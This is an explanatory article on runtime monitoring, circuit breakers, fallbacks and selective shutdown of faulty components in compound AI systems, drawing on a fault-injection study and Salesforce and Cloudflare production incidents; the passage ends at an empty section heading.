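# Runtime monitoring and selective shutdown of faulty components in compound AI systems

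## Compound AI systems and how one part is switched off

A compound AI system answers requests by passing data through several interacting parts, at least one of which is a machine-learning model. One example is a chatbot that searches the web before it answers. Any part can fail while the others still work. Runtime monitoring means measuring the parts while the system serves real users, and selective shutdown means taking only the faulty part out of service so that the rest can keep running.

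The usual definition of a compound AI system comes from a 2024 account by the computer scientist Matei Zaharia and colleagues. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which Zaharia co-wrote, repeats this definition and draws such a system as a graph, with arrows from each module to the modules that take its output as input. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) lists other components besides models, namely retrievers (which fetch documents), agents, tools and orchestrators (which coordinate the rest). The vocabulary is loose, and the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) treats "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline" as overlapping names for much the same thing.

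Here, a component is a part that can be replaced separately. Chen, Davis and colleagues ran a small test that shows why replacing parts one at a time makes sense. Their system had two modules, one that located the right entry in a table and one that solved the arithmetic problem in that entry. Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, located every entry but then judged 10.9 to be smaller than 10.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved every problem it received but sometimes located the wrong entry. The system performed poorly when either model did both tasks. Replacing the model in one module, so that Claude located the entries and Gemini solved the problems, eliminated the mistakes.

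### One request through a support assistant

In an invented example, an online shop runs a support assistant with five components, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The router, a small model, labels the message as a refund request. The retriever searches the shop's policy documents and returns the three passages closest in meaning to the message, one of which grants a full refund on damaged goods within 30 days. The language model receives the message, the order record and the three passages, and produces a structured instruction with an order number and an amount. The refund tool, an ordinary program, sends that instruction to the payment company and returns a confirmation number. The language model then writes a reply that includes the number. Finally, the output filter, a second small model, checks the reply for other customers' personal data and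 for promises the shop cannot keep, and passes or blocks it.

The refund tool sends the money before the output filter receives anything, so even a perfect filter can't stop a faulty refund. The retriever returns three passages whether or not any of them is relevant. If someone damages its index, the language model will write an equally fluent reply based on the wrong policy, and no component will report an error.

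### The control loop

A monitor is a process that measures a running component or its output and compares the measurement with a limit, called the threshold. The full loop is to measure, compare, alert a person, disengage the component, serve a fallback, test for recovery, and re-engage the component. Tools that only collect logs cover only the beginning of this loop. Cruz (2026) argues in *AI Runtime Infrastructure* that logging a failed run gives insight but does not restore the system, and that a system needs a way to intervene while it is still running.

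A monitor can measure roughly four kinds of thing.

| Measurement | In the support assistant | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Latency, the time a component takes | The refund tool normally answers in 0.8 seconds and now takes 30 | Fast wrong answers |
| Error rate | The share of refund calls that end in an error or run out of time | Wrong answers that arrive with a success code |
| Input and output distributions | The router's share of "refund" labels jumps from 12% to 40% | Faults that leave the mix unchanged; a bad batch of kettles also looks like a fault |
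| Quality scores | Another model grades whether each reply follows from the retrieved passages | Mistakes that the grading model shares |

Latency and error rate are easy to measure, and they catch many failures in an ordinary web service. They catch fewer in AI components because most AI failures return the normal success code with degraded content, as Paul and Nandy (2026) point out in *Compound AI System Reliability*. A loss of output quality that triggers no error or health check is called silent degradation, and only the methods in the last two rows of the table have much chance of detecting it. Those methods are new. After holding three workshops and reviewing 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are only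 starting to form.

The threshold determines how often the monitor acts on a healthy component (a false alarm) and how often it fails to act on a faulty one (a missed fault). Suppose the refund tool gets 20 calls a minute and, when healthy, fails at random on one call in a hundred. If the monitor trips when 3 or more of the 20 calls fail, it will trip by chance about 1.4 times a day. If the tool then goes bad and one call in ten fails, the monitor has a 32% chance of tripping in any given minute. Lowering the threshold to 2 failures raises that chance to 61% but causes about 24 false alarms a day. Counting failures over ten minutes distinguishes a healthy tool from a faulty one far better, but the fault may then run for several minutes before the monitor acts.

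No setting catches a fault that stays under the threshold. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers*, a short guide to the technique, lists gradual degradation and careful attacks among the things that can do harm while every metric stays within its normal range.

The alert should name the component where the trouble began, but that component can be hard to identify. In *Release It!* (2023), an interview about his book of the same name, the software engineer Michael Nygard described how a small initial fault may leave one line in a log, followed by thousands of entries about unresponsive services.

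Disengagement means switching a component out so that it no longer affects what the system does. It cannot always wait for the person who got the alert. Suppose the assistant can work on ten requests at once. Twenty refund requests a minute, at 0.8 seconds each, take up about a quarter of one slot on average. If the payment company slows down and each request takes 30 seconds, they fill all ten slots, and even customers who only want to know the opening hours have to wait. A circuit breaker is software that prevents this by stopping calls to a component after too many failures and later testing whether it has recovered. (The Alan Turing Institute also lists an unrelated training method of the same name, by Andy Zou and colleagues, which interrupts harmful internal representations while a model generates text.) A kill switch is a blunter control that immediately turns off one feature, rule,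 component or system, and is often operated by hand.

Whether software or a person should decide depends mostly on how fast the decision must be made and how much harm a mistake would do. Software can safely cut off the refund tool, since a false alarm only delays some refunds. It can also stop all replies when the output filter breaks. But the shop would want a named person to decide whether to send replies unfiltered. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends that operations staff be able to trip or reset any breaker and that the software log every change of state.

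The fallback replaces the disengaged component but need not do the job as well. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, give the example of an airliner's oxygen mask, which is no match for a pressurised cabin but lets passengers breathe. For the refund tool, the fallback might be a queue that staff work through the next morning, with a reply telling the customer so. For the language model, it might be a smaller model or a stored answer. Nygard, in his 2008 slides *Failure Comes in Flavors Part II*, warned that queueing work for later may change business rules and that this needs discussion. The shop's managers would need to decide whether it may promise a refund that nobody has yet approved.

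Testing for recovery usually means sending the component a trial call after a pause. One success is weak evidence of recovery, and TChannel's *Circuit Breaking*, the documentation of a networking library, requires a set number of successful trial calls before traffic returns. A refund tool needs extra care because a call that timed out may still have gone through, so repeating it could pay the customer twice. More generally, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of AI agents, does not count a quick switch to a backup as reliable if it duplicates a side effect. The shop should test the tool with a harmless status query and check each queued refund against the payment record before sending it.

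Switching a component back on can also go wrong. Sha and colleagues describe a cautious way to introduce a new software unit. The unit first receives live input while the system monitors its output without using it. Once that output has settled, the old unit is turned off and the new one is turned on. The same procedure suits a repaired retriever. A monitor can compare its passages with the fallback's for an hour before any customer's reply depends on them.

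### Fail open, fail closed, fail stale

When a component breaks, the system can let requests through without it (fail open), block them (fail closed), or keep using the component's last known good version (fail stale). In 2026, Cloudflare, which carries and screens traffic for other companies' websites, adopted a policy of using the last good configuration where it can. Where it cannot, its engineers have decided for each case whether reduced service or no service is better. For some services, Cloudflare has also considered letting customers choose between failing open and failing closed.

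For the assistant's retriever, failing stale is the best option. Yesterday's index holds nearly the same policies as today's, so the few wrong replies would be about policies that changed overnight. If the retriever failed open, the language model would answer without documents, using whatever its training data contained about refunds, and it might well invent a 60-day limit. If no old index survives, the shop could have the retriever fail open for small talk and closed for anything about money.

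Reverting the output filter to an older version works if the fault arrived with an update, but not if the filter's server is down or if the shop updated the filter because people had found a way around the old one. In those cases, the filter can either fail open, which lets replies through unchecked, or fail closed, which holds them back. A rough calculation helps to choose between them. Suppose the filter normally stops one reply in 500 because it would leak a stranger's address, and each leak harms the shop as much as 5,000 delayed replies. An unfiltered reply then does as much harm, on average, as ten delayed ones, so the filter should fail closed, with a holding message and a handover to staff. If the filter only caught spelling mistakes, the same calculation would favor failing open. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays at one in 500, but it may rise, because a filter that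 fails open gives attackers a reason to break it.

Blocking by default can itself cause an outage, as it did at Google in June 2025. An invalid quota update caused the company's API management system, which admits or refuses requests from outside programs, to reject them. According to Google's first analysis, relayed in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, engineers bypassed the quota check and most regions recovered within two hours, though one took much longer because of an overloaded database. In its later incident report, which the booking-software firm Ventrata passed on to its customers, Google promised to isolate the checking functions and make them fail open. Failing open is reasonable for a quota check, because a missed check does little harm compared with an outage for every customer.

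### The arithmetic of a chain

If a request needs every one of *n* components, and the components fail independently, the chance that all work is the product of their separate chances. Five components that each work 99% of the time give

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951,

so the assistant offers full service about 95.1% of the time, although no single part is down for more than 1%. Now let the shop bypass the refund tool when it fails. Some service remains whenever the other four work:

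0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961.

The assistant is completely down 3.9% of the time instead of 4.9%, which is the most that bypassing one part can achieve. If the shop could also do without the retriever, the assistant would be completely down 3.0% of the time.

Faster recovery often improves availability more. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* gives the standard formula for availability, which is the mean time between failures divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to recovery. A component that runs for 99 hours and then takes one hour to restore is available 99% of the time. If recovery takes six minutes instead, availability rises to 99.9%, and a system that needs five such components is available 99.5% of the time. Recovery time includes detection, so switching a component off in seconds helps little if its fault goes unnoticed for days.

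These figures assume that components fail independently, which is a strong assumption. Two components on the same cloud server go down together when it fails, and the monitor watching them may go down too. During Google's outage, some customers' monitoring also ran on Google Cloud and failed with everything else. If all five of the assistant's components share a single cause of failure, they are all down during the same 1% of the time. Full service then rises to 99%, higher than the product suggests, but the bypass gains nothing because the refund tool never fails alone. If the failures never overlap, full service is 95%. With each component fixed at 99%, dependence therefore moves the total only between 95% and 99%, but it has a much larger effect on how much a fallback helps. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents built on different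 models still typically share a prompt template, a source of evidence and overlapping training data. A backup language model that reads the same wrong passages will probably make the same mistake.

There is also reason to doubt the 99%. If a team tests the language model with correct passages, the result may not hold in service, where the model gets whatever the retriever returns. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), a study of what language-model pipelines lose at the hand-offs between their stages, reports losses of up to 40 points of accuracy. It also cites an experiment in which reading an earlier stage's output made the later stage worse. Software tests written by language models caught 25% of faults when the model wrote them alongside the code, but 14% when it wrote them after the code.

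Nor is the switch free. Suppose every request passes through the monitor and switch that make the bypass possible, and that they too work 99% of the time. The chance of some service is then 0.99⁴ × 0.99, which is 95.1% again, and the whole gain has gone. Tunctürk and colleagues met the same limit in a system where three models read official web pages on chemical hazards and a majority vote merged their answers. If *v* is the chance that the voting step itself fails and *m* the chance that at least two models fail, the system fails with probability

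*v* + (1 − *v*) *m*,

which never drops below *v*, however many models take part. They estimated that a vote failing on 5% of requests would lose most of its advantage over the middle one of the three models. Their test covered only nine substances, so the estimates are rough, but the floor follows from the formula alone. Whatever does the switching has to be much simpler and more reliable than the parts it switches.

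### Two older sources of the idea

Engineers faced this problem in factories before it arose in web services. In the early 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues saw that plants were keeping outdated control software because a faulty update could halt production. They developed the Simplex architecture, which let engineers replace a controller while the plant was running, with a trusted safety unit ready to take over. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audience members could insert any bug they liked into the control program without making the pendulum's control worse. Aviation engineers use the term run-time assurance for systems in which a monitor switches control from an unproven controller to a simpler, trusted one before a safety limit is crossed.

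Nygard brought selective disconnection to business software in *Release It!*, first published in 2007. The book's section *Circuit Breaker* starts with house wiring, where too many appliances on one circuit could heat the wires until they caught fire. In his 2008 slides, Nygard wrote that "Circuit Breaker exists to sever malfunctioning features." He also criticized retrying a failed call immediately. Faults tend to last for minutes or hours, so an immediate retry will most likely fail too, and it adds load to a service that is already struggling.

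Simplex needs a more capable monitor than Nygard's breaker, which counts failed calls. Sha's 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow program correct and have a fast one they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, and they set a timer. If it finishes in time and a quick pass confirms that the list is in order, they use its result. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is, because checking that a list is sorted is far easier than sorting it.

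Some parts of a compound AI system allow a check like that. The shop can refuse any refund larger than the price the customer paid, and a few lines of ordinary code will enforce the rule every time. No test that simple and certain exists for whether a written reply is true or fits the customer's case. The shop has to set a threshold on quality scores, which often come from another model and are sometimes wrong.

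## A fault-injection experiment on a six-part language-model pipeline

In work presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul and Nandy measured how far a fault in one component spreads and how much five protections reduce the damage. They first classified 150 reports of real failures. Then they built a compound AI system with six components and deliberately broke it in 23 ways, a method called fault injection. This method lets experimenters know exactly where and when a fault began, which operators of real systems rarely know.

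### 150 failures in real systems

Of the 150 reports, 97 came from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building applications on language models. The other 53 were anonymized reports from companies. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and have either affected users or paged an on-call engineer. Paul and Nandy left out cloud outages and other external causes unless the system's own design had made them worse.

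They sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes in five categories, by where the fault began. Retrieval accounted for 38 incidents, generation for 31, tools for 29, orchestration for 28, and integration (errors in the format of data passed between components) for 24. The most common mode, with 16 incidents, was an index that was out of date or no longer matched the rest of the system.

At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the retriever's index with a new embedding model. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system still used the old model for users' questions, and vectors from different models are not comparable. The average similarity between questions and retrieved passages fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever still returned its usual number of passages, and the language model wrote fluent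 answers from irrelevant documents. Nine days passed before a user complained and someone investigated.

Silent degradation like this was involved in 51% of the incidents. It took 4.2 days to detect on average, about 500 times as long as the 12 minutes for crashes. The true gap is probably wider, because the collection excludes silent faults that nobody found.

The problem with slow or crashing components is instead that the damage spreads quickly. In 8 of 10 incidents involving tool timeouts, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60 to 80% within minutes, because the orchestrator kept every waiting request in memory. In another incident, a tool returned malformed data and the orchestrator repeated the call all weekend, costing $2,400 in fees.

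### The testbed

The test system had a router, a retriever, a reranker (which sorts the retrieved passages by relevance), a language model, a tool executor that could call four outside services, and an orchestrator. The language model was GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 8B, both small models from 2024. Paul and Nandy designed one fault for each of the 23 failure modes. For example, they silently swapped the embedding model, slowed a tool down in steps of 200 milliseconds, and corrupted the precision of numbers in a message between two components.

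They ran each fault 100 times with and 100 times without each protection, and recorded four quantities:

- cascade depth, the number of components that the failure reaches
- time to detection
- blast radius, here the percentage of concurrent requests that the fault affects
- time to recovery

### The circuit breaker, step by step

A circuit breaker sits between a component and whatever calls it. The 2014 article *Circuit Breaker* describes three states.

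1. **Closed.** Calls pass through to the component, and the breaker records the failures. With Paul and Nandy's settings, five failures in 30 seconds trip it.
2. **Open.** The breaker stops calling the component and immediately returns a fallback response, so that nothing downstream has to wait for a timeout. This cool-down lasts 30 seconds.
3. **Half-open.** After the cool-down, the breaker lets a trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes and its count returns to zero. If it fails, the breaker opens for another cool-down.

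The terms "open" and "closed" come from electricity, where current flows only through a closed circuit. An open breaker therefore blocks calls, but a system that fails open lets requests through.

Designs differ in how much evidence of recovery they require. Hystrix, a library Netflix built for its own services, closes the breaker after one successful trial. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* requires several in a row, and any failure reopens the breaker at once. A partly recovered component that still fails on 30% of calls has a 70% chance of passing one trial but only a 17% chance of passing five in a row.

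Paul and Nandy adapted the breaker for AI components by having it also track quality scores, such as the relevance of retrieved passages, so that it can react to silent degradation. The breaker is then only as good as these scores, and each trial call needs one too.

### How many failures are too many

A fixed count such as five failures in 30 seconds is a poor threshold, because the failure rate it represents changes with traffic. Suppose a component handles 100 requests a second and normally fails on 0.2% of them. It produces about six errors every 30 seconds, enough to trip the breaker. Starting from zero, the fifth error arrives after 25 seconds on average. The breaker would open about once a minute and keep a healthy component out of service roughly half the time.

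Suppose the component gets one request every 10 seconds. Only three requests fall within 30 seconds, so the component can fail on every one without tripping the breaker. Under this rule, the breaker can act on a component that always fails only if the component gets at least ten requests a minute.

The right threshold also depends on where the breaker runs. If 50 servers share the 100 requests a second and each has its own breaker, each breaker handles only two requests a second and about 0.12 errors in 30 seconds, so false alarms nearly disappear. Moving the same traffic onto two large servers would bring many of them back, even with the same threshold. Paul and Nandy do not give their testbed's request rate, so readers cannot tell how well the threshold suited it.

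A percentage rule adjusts to the traffic, but it needs a minimum number of calls. Otherwise, if the only call in a minute failed, the failure rate would be 100%. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its guide to running reliable services, warns that alerts can become too sensitive when traffic is low.

Hystrix's circuit breaker required both a minimum number of requests and a minimum percentage of failures. With the defaults documented in its code (Netflix, 2012), the breaker trips if there were at least 20 requests in the last 10 seconds and at least 50% of them failed. It then waits 5 seconds before a trial request. At 100 requests a second, tripping takes 500 failures in 10 seconds, while a healthy component would have about two. Random errors therefore almost never cause false alarms. However, a dead component that gets fewer than two requests a second never trips the breaker. This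 would include the refund tool from the previous section, which gets 20 calls a minute.

Resilience4j's *CircuitBreaker*, the documentation of a newer library, describes a default breaker that trips when at least half of the last 100 calls failed, however long those calls took to arrive. Slow traffic therefore delays the breaker but doesn't prevent it from tripping. The simplest code in *Circuit Breaker* instead counts consecutive failures and resets the count to zero after every success.

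The table shows the calculated behavior of each rule. The calculations assume that errors in a healthy component are independent, that the breaker has a full record of successes when the component stops working, and that failed calls return immediately.

| Rule | Healthy, 100 calls a second, 0.2% errors | Dead, 100 calls a second | Dead, 20 calls a minute | Dead, 1 call every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
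| 5 failures in 30 seconds (Paul and Nandy) | Trips about once a minute | Trips in 0.05 seconds | 15 seconds | Never |
| 50% of at least 20 calls in 10 seconds (Netflix) | Practically never trips | 5 seconds | Never | Never |
| 50% of the last 100 calls (Resilience4j) | Practically never trips | 0.5 seconds | 2.5 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| 5 failures in a row (*Circuit Breaker*) | Practically never trips | 0.05 seconds | 15 seconds | 50 seconds |

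Counting consecutive failures is slow to catch partial faults, even though it looks best in the table. If a component handling 100 calls a second starts failing on one call in ten, five consecutive failures take about 18 minutes to occur on average, and by then more than 10,000 calls have failed. The two 50% rules would almost never trip.

For a component that normally fails on 0.2% of calls, a threshold of 5% makes more sense than 50%, as long as the minimum number of calls rises too. With a minimum of 20 calls, one error is enough to reach 5%, and a healthy component has about a 4% chance of at least one error in 20 calls. With a minimum of 100, reaching 5% takes five errors, and the chance of that many in 100 calls is about two in a million. A component with little traffic then needs a longer window or a second rule for consecutive failures.

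Netflix no longer develops Hystrix. It has shifted its attention from fixed settings to methods that adjust to an application's current performance, such as variable limits on simultaneous requests. It recommends Resilience4j for cases that still suit a conventional breaker.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, engineers must still decide how much a breaker should cut off. Brooker (2022) answers the title question of *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* with "maybe", and says engineers first need to know which problem they are trying to solve. *Circuit Breakers Are Not Enough*, an essay that draws on Brooker's work, gives the example of a database split by users' names. If only the part for names from A to H is overloaded, a breaker on the whole database also locks out Jane and Tracy, whose data is still available.

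The same problem arises in the testbed's tool executor, which calls four services. If each service gets a quarter of the calls and one stops working, the executor's failure rate is 25%. A breaker set to trip at a 50% failure rate would not trip, while one set to trip after a fixed number of failures may cut off all four services, so each service needs its own breaker.

### The other four protections

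A quality gate is a checkpoint that scores data on its way from one component to the next. The gate after the retriever uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The value is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Paul and Nandy set the gate to require an average similarity of at least 0.62 between the question and the retrieved passages. That threshold would have caught the mismatched embedding models on the first day, because similarity in that case fell from 0.78 to 0.41. A second gate, after the language model, checks whether the answer agrees with the passages.

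An average can hide a minority of bad passages. Paul and Nandy also describe a system in which 40% of the retrieved passages were irrelevant after an index rebuild. Accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and nobody noticed for eleven days. If relevant passages score 0.78 and irrelevant ones 0.41, this mixture averages 0.63, which is high enough to pass the gate. A gate that counted the passages below a limit would do better. Any such limit is specific to one embedding model, so engineers have to set it again when they deliberately change the model.

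Separate resource pools, also called bulkheads after the walls that divide a ship's hull, stop one component from using up what the others need. Paul and Nandy gave each component its own memory, connections and share of the permitted calls to outside services. In the support assistant from the previous section, a slow refund tool filled all ten slots for simultaneous requests. If the shop limits refunds to three slots and each refund takes 30 seconds, those slots handle six refunds a minute, and the other 14 go to the queue for staff. Customers asking about opening hours still have seven slots. Hystrix works similarly. By default, it gives a pool ten slots and no waiting line, and sends any further request straight to the fallback, according to LogicBig's programming tutorial *circuit breaker hystrix thread pool*.

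A resource pool is useful alongside a breaker because it doesn't depend on a failure threshold. It limits damage starting with the first slow call, even before the breaker has recorded enough failures to trip.

A typed interface checks that a message has the right form. If the refund tool expects an order number as text and receives the number 417 instead of "00417", the interface rejects the message before the tool can look up the wrong order. A semantic validator checks whether a value in the right form also makes sense, for example whether a refund is within the shop's limit. For the language model's replies, it checks whether the text answers the customer's question, which again requires an uncertain quality score.

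### Results and costs

| Protection | Effect in the testbed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Cascade depth fell from 3.8 to 0.4 components | Under 2 milliseconds per request, and 30 seconds of fallback responses after each trip |
| Quality gates | Caught 73% of silent degradation | A median of 120 milliseconds per request |
| Separate resource pools | Requests affected fell from 78% to 28% | 18% more memory at peak |
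| Semantic validators | Caught 81% of the semantic errors that passed format checks | 80 to 150 milliseconds |
| Typed interfaces | 92% fewer integration failures | 5 to 15 milliseconds per hand-over |

Paul and Nandy also report that systems with three or more of these protections recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, 71% less than the 28.7 minutes for systems with only unstructured monitoring. No single protection covered more than 40% of the failure modes.

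In a chain with five hand-overs, all five protections together would add roughly 0.23 to 0.35 seconds to a request. For systems that cannot tolerate this delay, Paul and Nandy recommend running the quality gates alongside the request and only logging what they find. Users would still receive the bad answers, but the operators would learn of the fault in far less than 4.2 days. Paul and Nandy would still use blocking gates for high-stakes outputs, which seems right. In the support assistant, for example, the shop could log doubtful small talk but hold doubtful refunds.

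### How far the numbers can be trusted

The direction of these results is believable, but the percentages deserve little weight because all the faults were injected into one system. Repeating a fault 100 times narrows the margin of error only for that system. Paul and Nandy acknowledge this, and note that systems with 20 or more components, nested agents or human reviewers can fail in ways that theirs cannot. They also drew the faults from the same list of failure modes that guided their choice of protections, so a typed interface, for example, should do well against the type errors its designers had in mind.

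A more serious gap is that the paper doesn't report how often false alarms occurred. A gate that blocked every answer would catch 100% of silent degradation, and a breaker that never closed would reduce cascade depth to zero. Without knowing how many good answers the gates blocked, readers can't judge whether catching 73% of the bad ones is a good result. The paper also doesn't report how useful the fallback responses were.

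The recovery times rest on a weak baseline, as Paul and Nandy admit. The comparison leaves out retrying failed calls with a growing pause between attempts, which most production teams already do. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) injected 12 types of fault into the tools of five AI agents. For the weakest agent, retries raised the success rate on timeout faults from as low as 30% to 100%. On stale data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever remedy they tried. A team that already retries may therefore gain less from a breaker on brief timeouts than the 71% suggests, and it would still lack a solution for silent faults such as stale data.

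The reported baseline, a recovery time of 28.7 minutes for systems without protections, is also hard to reconcile with the 150 incidents. If half of those incidents went unnoticed for 4.2 days on average, the average recovery time for all 150 must be more than two days. Paul and Nandy's slides describe a comparison of "matched incident cohorts" from different deployments, but the paper describes only one testbed. It is therefore unclear which systems the recovery times come from, and they cannot be typical of silent failures in service.

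Outsiders cannot inspect the 53 company incidents, which came from a small number of organizations. Two researchers classified all 150 incidents independently and reached high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect), but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences. One incident cannot have happened as described. A Python program supposedly sent a confidence threshold of 0.85 to a TypeScript program and got back 0.85000000000000001, which failed a test for exact equality and caused the system to silently drop 23% of its results.

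Both languages normally store such numbers in standard double precision, where representable values near 0.85 lie about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart. The two reported numbers differ by 10⁻¹⁷ and round to the same stored value, so an equality test would pass. The Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* explains the same effect with 0.1 and 0.10000000000000001. The stored value is slightly below 0.85, and printing it to 17 digits gives 0.84999999999999998. One program may have compared the numbers as text or used another number format, but then the reported cause is wrong. Paul and Nandy nevertheless count this incident among the failures that typed interfaces eliminate. The error suggests that nobody reproduced the incident, though it does not discredit the other 149 reports.

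*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) provides better evidence that tool faults damage quality without stopping the system. Researchers placed a fault injector between AI agents and their tools, then combined two model sizes (20 billion and 120 billion parameters), three software frameworks and three fault conditions in an experiment with 1,350 cells. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the larger model still ran 91.1% of its tasks to completion. A monitor that counted only completed tasks would have missed most of the damage. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. That share did differ between frameworks, which suggests that error handling matters more than model size, at least for these two models.

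### Circuit breakers in production at Salesforce

*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad and Arora, 2026) describes more than a year of running such a system at the software company Salesforce. Agentforce, one product that runs on the system, lets companies deploy AI agents for work such as customer support. The system serves more than 8,000 enterprise users and runs about 722,000 language-model calls on an average day. A request typically needs two to four models, such as an embedding model, a classifier and a dialogue model.

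Every component has its own circuit breaker. When a component fails or times out, the orchestrator receives a structured error message instead of a crash and can choose another route. If the database query tool fails, for example, the agent falls back to reasoning from text. Prasad and Arora report that agents stayed available more than 95% of the time even during partial model outages.

That figure shows that per-component breakers can work at scale, but not how much they contribute. Prasad and Arora give no thresholds and no comparison with the breakers turned off. Agents call the database tool in only about a quarter of requests, so if that tool alone failed, around 75% of requests would succeed with no protection. Every request needs the embedding model, so if it failed, availability without a fallback would be zero. Interpreting the 95% therefore requires knowing which models failed,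 which Prasad and Arora do not report. Their measure also counts any answer as available, whether or not it is right, including when an agent estimates a sales total from text because it cannot query the database.

The study is more informative about timing, which the testbed experiment barely covered. The dialogue model takes 3 to 5 seconds to reply, so Hystrix, with Netflix's default time limit of one second, would count every healthy reply as a failure. Salesforce shuts down idle models to save money, and the dialogue model then takes about 150 seconds to restart. The embedding model has to start first, so the first user after a quiet period waited about 180 seconds. Starting all the models in a chain as soon as a request reaches one of them cut this wait to about 65 seconds.

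A breaker with Paul and Nandy's 30-second cool-down could keep reopening in such a system. While it is open, the model receives no requests and may shut down. The next trial call reaches a model that is still starting, times out, and reopens the breaker. Salesforce's service queues and retries the first requests to a model that is starting up, which should prevent some of these false alarms. In systems that don't do this, engineers would have to account for start-up time when setting the cool-down and the time limit for trial calls.

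Salesforce also uses separate pools for computing power. Early on, models competed for the same processors, but now each model scales with its own traffic. In one tenfold surge of requests, calls to the embedding model rose tenfold, calls to the dialogue model six- to sevenfold, and calls to the database tool only two- to threefold.

Prasad and Arora found that measuring each model separately still missed some problems, because a model could stay within its own time limit and yet, in combination with others, make the whole agent too slow. They therefore began tracking each request from end to end and recording how long each component took, which shows engineers which component is delaying the others.

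## Cloudflare's two outages of late 2025

On 18 November 2025, a faulty data file for a machine-learning model that detects bots broke Cloudflare's network. Engineers took about two hours to find the cause and then less than an hour to repair the network. On 5 December, a kill switch caused a second outage. Cloudflare then spent several months changing how its network handles faulty components.

### A model inside a proxy

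When someone opens a website that uses Cloudflare, the request reaches a Cloudflare server first. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that the server sets up the encrypted connection and passes the request to the core proxy, a program that runs a series of modules on it. One module applies firewall rules, another defends against floods of hostile traffic, and a third, Bot Management, estimates whether a bot sent the request. Another program then returns a stored copy of the page or fetches the page from the website's own server. Together, these programs form a compound AI system, although most of its components are ordinary software.

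The model in Bot Management gives every request a bot score. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores*, a score of 1 means that a request almost certainly came from a bot, and 99 means that it almost certainly came from a human. A 0 means that the module did not compute a score. Customers use the scores in their own rules, for example to block every request that scores below 30.

The model bases its score on features, which are individual traits of a request. A file lists the features the model should use. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to all its servers, because bot operators change their methods quickly.

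In November 2025, Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older version of the proxy to a newer one. Its engineers had written the newer version from scratch in Rust, which made responses 10 milliseconds faster (InfoQ, 2025). Both versions read the same feature file.

### From a database permission to a crash

The trouble began with a change meant to make a database safer. The database spreads its data over many machines, and queries normally go to a combined table that gathers the results. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that users could also see descriptions of the underlying tables on each machine. They wanted to set limits for each user so that one user's bad query could not disrupt the others.

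The program that builds the feature file looked up a table's columns with a query that gave the table's name but not its database. Before the change, the query returned each column once. Afterwards, it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, and the program wrote the duplicates into the file as extra features.

Bot Management reserves memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, well below the limit, but the faulty file exceeded it, so the number of features must have more than tripled. Prince writes that the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit, since doubling would give only about 120 features.

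In the newer proxy, the code that loaded the file checked the limit and produced an error. It then called `unwrap`, a Rust method that extracts a successful result but stops the program if there is an error. The proxy crashed, and visitors got an error page. The affected services included ChatGPT, Claude, Spotify and X, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering newsletter.

The limit caught the kind of fault it should catch, but the proxy had no fallback. The previous feature file, which was only minutes old, would have been a good one.

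### The same fault in the older proxy

The older proxy kept serving traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero. Although zero officially means "not computed", a rule that blocks scores below 30 also blocks zero. Customers with such rules therefore turned away large numbers of real visitors. Customers whose rules didn't use bot scores noticed no problems.

The same fault hit two versions of the same system at once, so most of the difference in outcome must come from how each version handled a bad file. The visible failure probably did more harm per customer, because it took down websites whose owners had no interest in bot scores. The silent failure would have been much harder to find if it had happened alone, because the proxy reported no errors and a blocked human looks the same in the statistics as a blocked bot. A monitor on the distribution of scores would have caught it immediately,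 since the share of zeros jumped to 100%.

Cloudflare did not assign customers to the two proxies at random, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Prince also does not report how many customers used each version or how many real visitors the older one turned away. The crashes alerted engineers within minutes, and nobody knows how long the false scores would have lasted without the crashes.

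Nobody seems to have chosen zero as a sensible fallback either. A score of zero made the older proxy fail closed for customers who blocked low scores and fail open for everyone else. A default of 99 would have let every bot through. Customers can avoid both problems with rules that treat a missing score separately, such as one that blocks only scores from 1 to 29.

### Detection and diagnosis

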